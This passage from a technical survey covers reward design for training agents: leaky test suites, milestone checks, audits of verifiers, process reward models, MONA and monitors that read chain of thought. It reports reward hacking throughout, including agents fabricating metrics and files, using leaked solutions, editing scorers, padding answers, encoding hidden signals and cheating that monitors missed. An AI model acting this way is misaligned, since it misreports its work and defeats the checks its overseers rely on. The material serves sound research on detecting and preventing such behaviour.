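In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found much less harm from the natural faults in a real set of programming tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a replacement set of about a hundred. After 400 steps, the two versions' scores on unseen problems differed by only 0.20 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Yet of the 2,821 rewards given to programs that would have failed the larger set, about half went to programs that were definitely wrong.

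These wrong programs varied from problem to problem, so there was no single trick to learn. Reusing a faulty refund check across hundreds of tasks is more like the arithmetic experiment, where one word worked on every sum.

### An experiment in which the true reward is known

It is hard to measure how much a faulty check distorts partial credit, because partly correct work rarely has an exact value. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate that value.

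The task is to explain the decisions of a *gate*, a program that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls based on ten features, such as the user's role and where the data is going. The model is given the gate's rules and its decision, and writes an explanation of two to four sentences. If a rule blocks anyone from sending passwords to a public website, for example, the type of data and its destination are enough to determine the decision, and the user's role is irrelevant. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that determines a given decision.

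Precision P is the share of the features the explanation cites that belong to at least one of these sets. Recall R is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for naming the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of faulty check and audited each one without training a model. They wrote explanations of known quality: faithful, half complete, padded with every feature, without reasons, with the wrong decision, or citing only irrelevant features. From these they calculated two numbers:

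- The *selection error* is how often the check prefers the worse of two explanations. A tie counts as half an error.
- The *signed gap* is the check's average score minus the average true score. It is positive for an optimistic check.

Finally, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each check, and used the exact program to score explanations for four gates that the model had not seen in training. The model started at 0.731. Two numbers in the last column mean two training runs:

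| What the check rewards or gets wrong | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong (exact reward) | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only: rewards naming the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: rewards features that together settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only: rewards covering a full reason, ignores extras | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
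| Noise: misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise: misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise: misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories: confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules: one of the gate's rules is missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge: a model decides which features the text cites | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

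Exact-reward training reached 0.871 on average. In the first run with the sufficiency check, the measured reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. One late example cited eight features, only three of which mattered. It scored 1.00 on the check, but its precision was 0.375 and its true reward was 0.55. The recall-only check led to the same behaviour. Its equivalent in the refund task would be a check for *any* refund of $40, which an agent could pass by issuing refunds of several different amounts.

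The outcome-only check failed differently, because its requirement was too easy. Almost every explanation named the right decision, so all eight in a group usually scored 1. This reward collapse left 137 of the 150 steps with no signal.

Three of the faults did little or no harm. A missing rule changed some scores but seldom changed which explanation scored higher, and GRPO learns mainly from how explanations compare. Coarse categories were also mostly harmless, although one of the two runs fell slightly below the range the researchers had defined as harmless. The LLM judge was too generous at the start of training, and the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit it. The audit suggested that it would not, and the result matched training with exact rewards. Because this was only one run with one judge, it is better evidence for auditing judges than for trusting them.

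Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic checks do more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error, but their table shows this only after adjusting for the share of steps that gave any signal. The recall-only check and 15% noise had almost the same selection error and ended with similar true rewards, though the recall-only check gave a signal on half the steps and noise on all of them. The measured rewards clearly differed, rising almost to 1 under the recall-only check and staying well below the true reward under noise. A designer who watched only the measured reward would have missed the problem with the recall-only check.

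#### What held up in the repeat experiments

The team repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several training settings. Training with the sufficiency check produced a lower true reward than exact-reward training in all ten comparisons, and the gap exceeded two standard errors in seven. These runs gave stronger support to the claim about optimism. With matching settings, the recall-only check lowered the true reward by 0.122, while 15% noise lowered it by 0.018.

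The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency check lowered performance by 0.218 on average in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable weights and their numerical precision, but none explained the difference. In one case, giving a weaker model more preparation before reinforcement learning raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, which suggests that a model needs some competence before it can exploit a check.

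The audit can therefore flag a problem but not predict how serious it will be. The selection errors in the table come from an audit the team ran after the original training, so only the repeat experiments tested the audit's predictions. The model's task was also to write short explanations of decisions, which is very different from operating office software for 50 steps.

### Auditing the refund checks

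The same audit works for milestones. The designer saves several runs, scores each by hand and compares those scores with what the checks give. The table below does this for three sets of checks:

- *Existence checks* confirm that the agent opened the order and that a return, a refund and a notice exist, but not what they contain.
- *Paid-only checks* are correct except that they reject a refund until the payment has cleared, which takes a day.
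- *Final success* is the outcome reward.

| Saved run | True score | Existence checks | Paid-only checks | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the whole task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Submits the return, refunds $40, sends no notice | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Submits the return and stops | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drafts a return, refunds $400, notifies another customer | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
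| Opens the order and stops | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Selection error** | | **0.18** | **0.04** | **0.32** |
| **Signed gap** | | **+0.13** | **−0.08** | **−0.29** |

Fourteen pairs of runs have different true scores. The existence checks rank two of these pairs in the wrong order and tie a third, which counts as half an error, so the selection error is 2.5/14, or 0.18. All three pairs include the run with the $400 refund. If the other seven runs in a GRPO group only opened the order, this run would get as large an advantage as if it were the group's only success. With correct checks, all eight runs would score 0.25 and have zero advantage, so the agent would learn nothing from the group, which is better than reinforcing the $400 refund.

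Final success has the highest selection error, but only because of ties. It never scores a worse run above a better one. A designer should therefore count ties separately from such reversals, because a reversal is misleading and not just uninformative.

The audit's result depends on which examples it includes. Without the $400 run, the existence checks would appear to make no errors. They would also meet CUA-Gym's two conditions on scores, because they give 1 to the completed task and 0 to the starting state. The audit needs near misses for each check, several valid solutions, and real runs by the agent before training.

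Real runs show which mistakes this agent tends to make. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger test set. These counts closely predicted which problems would later give undeserved rewards (a rank correlation of 0.80).

A program can also generate near misses. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) altered tool calls in many ways and measured how many wrong calls each version of a check accepted. A check that only looked for the required fields accepted 87%. Confirming the tool's name reduced this to 75%, and confirming the values reduced it to 37%. Rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text brought it to zero.

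The figure of zero applies only to the errors that Ray generated. These tests also contained no correct tool calls, so they couldn't reveal false failures. With only bad examples, the strictest check would always score best, even if it rejected everything. In a separate test on mathematics answers, a stricter program removed the false passes but could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for the more lenient one.

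### How agents earn credit they don't deserve

Agents also find shortcuts that the designer didn't think to include in an audit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computing tasks that offered shortcuts but could also be completed honestly. The share of attempts with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An attempt could count as an exploit even if the final answer was correct.

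The most common type of exploit (31%) was *sequence manipulation*, in which the agent skips required work or fabricates its results. One task asked for a trained prediction model and a report on its accuracy. The submission check required only three numbers and a model file, so the agent made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Another 24% of exploits used information the agent was not supposed to have, such as answers left in a nearby folder. Other agents altered the program that measured their performance.

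Fabricated intermediate files directly threaten milestone rewards, because a designer may check only the final result carefully. In Thaman's linked tasks, a program recalculates each intermediate result from the earlier ones and rejects a file that merely has the right format. The exploit rate rose sharply in chains of five tasks, to an average of 8.1%. Thaman attributes the rise to the fifth task being the first whose result the agent couldn't verify itself.

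Harder tasks also led to more exploits. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models, and from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. The increases for the Claude models are too small to be significant individually, but no model's rate fell.

Thaman cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring programs and verifying individual steps. Task success barely changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 main rates, so the two figures evidently cover different sets of runs.

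Newer models don't show a steady trend. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had passed the checks on five benchmarks. They call a pass *unearned* if the agent didn't do the intended work, and a *violation* if there is also evidence that it deliberately exploited the scoring. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation changed as follows:

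| Developer | Earlier model | Next model tested | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Codex: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Many of these agents had found the official solution in the project's version history. The models did not all have the same access to that history or to the internet, so different test conditions may partly explain the drops. Rates on the other four benchmarks were much lower, at 13% or less. SWE-Bench Pro accounted for 138 of the 196 tasks with violations, so much of the problem came from a few leaks that a designer could close.

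An agent can get undeserved credit without cheating. GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on 2% of its passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but another 28% were unearned passes with no clear evidence of exploitation. The classifications come mainly from language models. These classifications matched the human verdict on all 31 sampled runs where two of the researchers agreed, but the researchers disagreed on another eight.

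Other work describes shortcuts that could pass a poorly chosen milestone:

- *Using a tool for show.* The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a search tool and then answer from memory. A milestone for searching would pay them.
- *Replacing evidence.* In *Tmax* (2026), an agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to read, created placeholders with the same names and wrote the expected table by hand. The final check gave it zero, but a milestone that only required the files to exist would have passed.
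- *Temporary repairs.* Agents in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark about fixing broken computer systems, sometimes restored a service briefly without making the lasting repair. A second check some time later could catch this.

### Warning signs during training

An audit covers the agent's behaviour before training, but training changes that behaviour. The designer should therefore plot each milestone's pass rate separately, along with the rate of final success on tasks outside the training set.

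| Warning sign | What to look for | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone rate rises but final success stays flat | Fabricated results, or a milestone that doesn't help | Correct or remove the milestone, and reduce the weight of partial credit |
| The agent keeps making and undoing the same change | A bonus that it can collect twice, or credit that survives the reversal | Reward changes in progress |
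| Almost every run suddenly passes a milestone | A shared shortcut, or a skill that the agent has mastered | Tighten the check if there is a shortcut; otherwise drop the milestone |
| Final success rises but the milestone rate doesn't | Successful runs that the check rejects | Accept the valid route, or drop the milestone |

The first sign has appeared in several experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward was a weighted sum of correctness and four measures of good behaviour. Around step 1302, the behaviour scores were still rising but accuracy had begun to fall, because the agent could earn the easier behaviour points without a correct answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this pattern a scissor curve.

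In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model judged the individual steps of an agent that edited videos. After update 30, the step reward rose while the outcome reward fell, possibly because the agent spent too many turns on inspection and reflection. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, only slightly more than the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

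The success rate can also stay flat even when the milestone check is working, because the refund agent may learn to create returns well before it learns to issue the right refund. Reading a sample of runs that passed the milestone should show whether they contain real returns.

Current-state credit removes the reward for work that the agent has undone, as in PartHackBench, but it doesn't discourage pointless repetition. *Lean4AgenticRL*, by Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), adds a penalty for repetition. The method rewards stages of a coding task, and a language model judges some of them. An agent could satisfy this judge by running the same test several times, so a program gives a negative reward for repeated or empty commands. The program never gives a positive reward, because that would give the agent something new to exploit.

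The method also limits the stage reward. A step with no penalty gets at most −0.8 in a failed run and at least 0.5 in a successful one. If some runs in a group succeed, but fewer than 75%, the algorithm uses only the outcome and not the stage rewards.

Sudden saturation calls for a quick response. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) reports that reward hacking usually appeared early in training and could cause a collapse from which the model never recovered. Saving the model frequently lets the designer return to a version from before the problem and helps them find when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the start and end of training can reveal a shortcut but not when it began.

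False failures can stall training as well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model that simulates software environments by asking a judge to tell the model's output from the real environment's response. Training barely progressed, mainly because the judge often rejected output that was almost identical to the real response.

When an exact check is impractical to run every time, using it occasionally may be enough. Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact check in one of every ten training steps mostly prevented their models from levelling off, but preventing collapse required it in one of every two. The models usually kept the behaviour that the faulty check wrongly rewarded, but they learned to combine it with correct answers.

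After repairing a check, the designer should replay the runs that exploited it and let the agent try again. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked an agent's route to a hidden answer and confirmed that the route was closed by replaying the recorded run. But another copy of the protected material remained elsewhere in the environment, and the agent found it in one of seven new attempts.

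## Choosing between milestone checks and judged steps

Suppose the refund agent opens thirty other customers' profiles before it finds order 1042 and completes the task. All four milestones pass and no other order has changed, so the run gets full reward, although the agent has read thirty people's personal details for no reason. The designer could make this a forbidden event, but only if they thought of it. Anyone who read the agent's actions would notice it immediately.

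This is the main attraction of judged process supervision, in which a person, a language model or a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Much of the early work on it was in mathematics, where a final answer is easy to check but the reasoning behind it is not.

### From human labels to model judges

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared rewarding steps with rewarding answers on grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, defined as a step that was wrong or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The researchers used the resulting 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions to train a PRM to predict whether a solution was still correct after each step. During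 training, the language model generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one the PRM scored highest. VPR later used a similar procedure with a solver in place of the PRM.

Supervising the steps hardly improved the answers. Models that imitated human-written solutions got 22.3% of answers wrong, compared with 23.5% for models trained on final answers alone. The reasoning differed more, as 12.4% of solutions with the right answer contained a faulty step after training on final answers, compared with 3.8% after training with the PRM. But the PRM-trained model had also learned from human-written solutions, which probably explain much of the gap. When a model only imitated those solutions and a reward model chose among its answers, 4.4% of the solutions with the right answer contained a faulty step.

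Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed annotators solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

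The PRM's score for a whole solution was the product of its probabilities that each step was correct. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, the PRM picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. They did not train a model to maximise its scores, which would have been a much harder test of the PRM.

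Human labels are expensive, so later projects often replaced them with estimates. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, a program can sample several continuations from each step and label the step with the share that reach the right answer.

A general language model can also judge steps without any labels. In *ClawGUI*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter agent to operate phone apps. After each action, the much larger Qwen3.5-72B judged whether the action had helped, using screenshots from before and after it and the list of earlier actions. The algorithm added this score to the outcome reward. On emulated phones, a program can inspect the apps' databases to help determine the outcome. Physical phones don't allow that access, so when ClawGUI trains on them, a model has to judge the outcome as well.

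The agent completed 17.1% of 117 test tasks, up from 11.1% before training. With GRPO and outcome rewards alone, it completed 14.5%, or three fewer tasks. The two runs differed in training algorithm as well as reward, so they don't show how much the judge contributed. ADMIRE's experiments compared the two kinds of reward more directly, and milestones beat judging every step on both phone benchmarks.

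### Coverage, cost and error

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes labelling every k-th step as a compromise between labelling every step and labelling only the outcome. Milestones are also a compromise, but the task determines how far apart they are. If the refund agent takes 50 actions, the four milestones may leave long stretches without feedback, whereas a judge can score all 50.

A judge may not have the evidence to score an agent's steps well. An agent's action may change a record that no screenshot displays, whereas a mathematical solution is entirely on the page and the judge only has to decide whether each step is valid. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, asked people to rate agents' progress from logs of the agents' runs. Runs that passed the official tests averaged 8.86 out of 10, and runs that failed averaged 7.88.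 The logs often didn't show whether the final files were right, which a program could determine by opening them.

A milestone check takes work to write for each new task but costs almost nothing to run. A judge needs little preparation, but every action it scores adds to the cost. One update on the refund task, with eight runs of 50 actions, requires 400 judgements, so 100 updates require 40,000. If each judgement cost a tenth of a cent, the total would be $40, which is far more than the price of a model-written check but less than the price of five hours of an expert's time. Judges are therefore most economical for tasks that the agent will attempt only a few times.

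Both methods make errors, but a designer can usually trace a faulty check to a line of code, correct it and rescore the saved runs. A judge's errors are harder to locate, and even people disagree about which steps are wrong. The 12.4% error rate that Uesato and colleagues reported falls to 2.1% if only errors marked by both annotators count, and rises to 22.8% if one annotator's mark is enough. Errors also accumulate over a run. If a judge is right about 95% of steps and its errors are independent, it would score every action correctly in only 8% of 50-action runs.

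Judges are also easier to influence, because the agent often produces part of what they read. A well-written log entry can raise a judge's score but has no effect on a check that adds up refunds in the database. Still, the judge that Arunkumar and colleagues tested did no harm in training, and the judges in PartHackBench resisted most attempts to inflate their scores. But a designer can find weak points in a short program by reading it, which isn't possible with a language model's weights.

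A judge can be more flexible than a milestone when the agent finds a new solution. A milestone for opening order 1042 penalises a failed run that used the refund button on the search page, while a judge could recognise that the agent had selected the right order. Still, judges tend to favour steps that look sensible to them. Lightman and colleagues' annotators gave negative labels to both wrong and "unreasonable" steps. A check on the final state accepts any route to that state, including one that no judge would have approved in advance.

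### Approval as a safeguard against long tricks

Sometimes a designer wants a judge to discourage strange routes to a milestone. Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds over $25, and a poorly designed milestone check compares the refund with the lamp's *current* price on the order. The agent could lower that price to $20 and refund $20, and the check would pass even though the customer is owed $40. Changing the price earns no reward by itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces it because a reward follows.

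Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action only on

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards for later actions don't count. Lowering the lamp's price therefore earns credit only if the overseer considers it a good way to begin a refund. The overseer doesn't have to detect the trick, and can withhold approval simply because the price change serves no clear purpose.

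A milestone bonus doesn't provide this protection by itself, because most training algorithms also credit the bonus to earlier actions. Rewarding only the action that completes a milestone would remove the incentive to prepare a trick, but it would also leave the earlier work toward the milestone unrewarded. The overseer's approval is meant to reward that work.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods gave the same reward at each step and differed only in that ordinary reinforcement learning let the reward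 for the code affect how the model learned to write tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others.

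Farquhar and colleagues found that the outcome reward was enough to produce the hidden signal, even without the penalty. They once reversed the penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the model still conveyed it through tone.

The approval has to be a prediction, because when the researchers instead based it on what happened after a frozen model finished the loan task, the agent learned to influence that model and the hacking returned. This rules out several convenient sources of step rewards, including PRMs trained on sampled continuations, which learn from outcomes, and BEACON, which credits earlier actions for a milestone that the agent later reached.

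MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers. It also discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks people could still find and fix. Their language-model experiments had only two steps per task, far fewer than office work takes.

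Later work has not yet shown that a trained overseer can replace a trusted one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a small puzzle in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the published results, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA and a perfect overseer behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best trained overseer, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

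### The risk of grading the reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge that reads it can discover intentions that the actions don't reveal. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how GPT-4o monitored a stronger model during training on coding tasks. The stronger model often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, and the monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

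The researchers then reduced the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one case, the model's reasoning discussed an ordinary bug, and the model then deleted the line that made the test fail. The monitor read only the reasoning, so it couldn't see the edit. It might have caught more cheating if it had also seen the model's actions. OpenAI still recommends against strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, because developers would lose a useful source of warnings.

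A judge that supplies rewards should therefore see the agent's actions and their results, but not its reasoning. ClawGUI's judge works this way. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its findings don't affect the reward.

Milestone checks don't grade an agent's reasoning, but training on them may still change it. *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* (CoT is chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) reports that training with a monitor can make reasoning less revealing even when the monitor sees only the final output. This is plausible with GRPO, which applies a run's advantage to every token the agent wrote, including the reasoning. Two countermeasures made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with equal or better task performance. These monitors judged outputs, so the results don't show how much checks on a database would affect the reasoning.

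Developers have also graded reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an OpenAI report on such cases. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the reasoning remained about as easy to monitor as before. The reviewers still thought the training could have hidden evidence of misaligned goals and affected later models that learned from the same outputs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises similar concerns about Anthropic, and adds that the company did not rely much on readable reasoning in its own case for safety. A designer who uses model judges should at least log the exact text each one receives.

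### Using a judge only when every run fails

A designer can limit a judge's influence by consulting it only when the program has nothing to teach. Agrawal and colleagues built VeriGate on this idea. It treats each group of runs as follows:

- If some runs succeed and others fail, it uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
- If all runs succeed, the PRM also stays off.
- If all runs fail, the PRM scores every step.

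In a group of failures, the credit for step j is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that answer:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

Here S is the number of steps. The algorithm subtracts the whole group's average from each of these sums and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A step therefore gets more credit if good steps follow it.

Agrawal and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the unweighted average accuracy:

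| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| PRM score as the whole reward | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| PRM score for whole answers, only when all runs fail | 26.7% | not reported |
| PRM credit for each step, in every group | 21.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues report them as relative improvements of about 20% and 12%, which look larger because a small gain on a very hard test, where scores start low, is a large percentage increase. For example, the 7B model's score on one competition rose by 50%, from 6.67% to 10%, which is consistent with three correct answers out of 30 instead of two.

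The rule for when to use the PRM matters more than how VeriGate divides the credit. With the small model, step-by-step PRM credit in every group did worse than no PRM. Using the PRM only in failed groups did better than no PRM, even when it gave each answer just one score.

In the experiments, when a model optimised PRM scores directly, the scores rose quickly but the number of correct answers barely changed. Wrong answers with high scores tended to be longer, with more steps and certain stock words. Agrawal and colleagues then scored the answers with a second PRM not used in training. The model trained on PRM scores averaged 0.51 on the original PRM but only 0.03 on the second. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so its scores depended less on which PRM was used. However, fewer than 2% of the answers from either model were correct, so this comparison shows less exploitation of the PRM but not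 better results.

In VeriGate's formula, subtracting the average cancels any trick that raises all the sums in a group equally, but it doesn't cancel the effect of padding an answer with extra steps. Suppose the PRM gives every step 0.8. A two-step answer has sums of 1.6 and 0.8, and a four-step answer has sums of 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. The average is 1.73, so the update favours the first two steps of the longer answer and discourages both steps of the shorter one. This bias would matter more for an agent, which can easily add pointless clicks. Averaging the remaining scores instead of summing them would remove it.

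When all of an agent's runs fail, the algorithm can compare how many milestones each run passed and consult a judge only if the numbers are equal. The judge will rarely be needed if failed runs usually stop at different milestones. But if almost all of them stall before the first milestone, most failed groups will tie, and a judge could help the agent get started. VeriGate's mathematics problems did not offer this option, and its results cover only mathematics, so combining milestones with a judge would need testing.

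### Checklists tied to executable tests

A judge can also answer specific questions about a run instead of rating each action. Qin and colleagues generate these questions as follows:

1. A language model reads the task's instruction and its official test program, and writes a checklist. It sees no runs and no reference solution.
2. Each item quotes the instruction and states how to verify it. A program confirms that the quotation is real and that any test the item refers to exists.
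3. A second model reads the log of a run and answers yes, no or "not enough evidence" for each item. It must ignore the agent's own claims.
4. The score is the share of yes answers among the items it could decide. A script can then add the official result as one more item, so a failed run with nine yes answers scores 9/10.

The checklist score separated successful runs from failed ones slightly better than a single overall rating by the same judge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the improvement was 0.056 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.118). The checklist also agreed with people's preferences between two runs 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the overall rating.

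Tying an item to a test doesn't mean the test has confirmed it, because the second model still answers from the log and the official result doesn't show which test failed. To see whether the answers depended on the evidence, Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive value in the log with a wrong one. The model still answered yes on about 22% of the items that had originally received a yes.

In software repair, reading the logs was often not enough to distinguish a successful run from a failed one. In 58 of 74 pairs where one run had fixed the bug and the other had not, both runs received the same checklist score. In one pair, both runs satisfied every item, and only the official tests showed which had fixed the bug.

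Qin and colleagues designed the checklist for evaluation and warn that an agent could learn to fabricate the evidence if a developer used the checklist as a reward. The scoring rule could also reward an agent for hiding its failures. A run with four yes answers and two no answers scores 0.67. If the agent avoids displaying the evidence for the two failures, the judge may leave them undecided, which would raise the score to 1.

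For training, it would be safer to run the tests directly. Across 87 tasks, existing tests covered 82.3% of the checklist items, a program could have checked another 14.9%, and the remaining 2.8% required judgement. The checklist then helps find milestones quickly, and the judge handles only the items that a program can't check.

### Which method suits which task

In their survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, Hu and colleagues observe that developers increasingly combine several kinds of reward because the most reliable ones are hard to extend to new tasks. The right combination depends on how much of the result a program can verify.

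Database tasks need a judge least, since almost everything that matters is in the records. A monitor that doesn't affect the reward can check for problems such as an agent reading customer profiles unnecessarily, and the designer can turn recurring problems into forbidden events.

In software repair, tests should determine success, but the agent must not write those tests, given what happened in MONA's programming experiment. A test the agent writes can still be a milestone if a program confirms that it fails on the original code and passes on a known correct repair.

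Open-ended research is harder to check. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited source and recalculate a figure from its data, but it can't decide whether an argument is sound or a search was thorough. A judge has to assess the rest, preferably by answering narrow questions. Qin and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about a run's overall progress but completely about individual requirements, although they were compared on just 12 requirements.

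Writing tasks have few useful milestones. An outline or a first draft may help one writer and not another, so there is little reason to reward either. The judge should compare finished texts, and the designer should regularly check the judge's preferences against those of people and a second judge.

| Task | Reward from programs | Reward from a judge | Main risk to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database work | Final records, milestones and forbidden events | None, except to separate failed runs with equal milestones | Harmful or wasteful actions that leave the records unchanged |
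| Software repair | Tests that the agent can't read or change, and a confirmed test that reproduces the bug | Usually none | Altered tests and leaked solutions |
| Open-ended research | Accurate quotations, working sources and reproducible figures | Relevance, coverage and soundness, through specific questions | Padding, and searches the agent doesn't use |
| Writing | Length, format and required facts | Most of the reward, based on the finished text | A style that pleases the judge but not readers |
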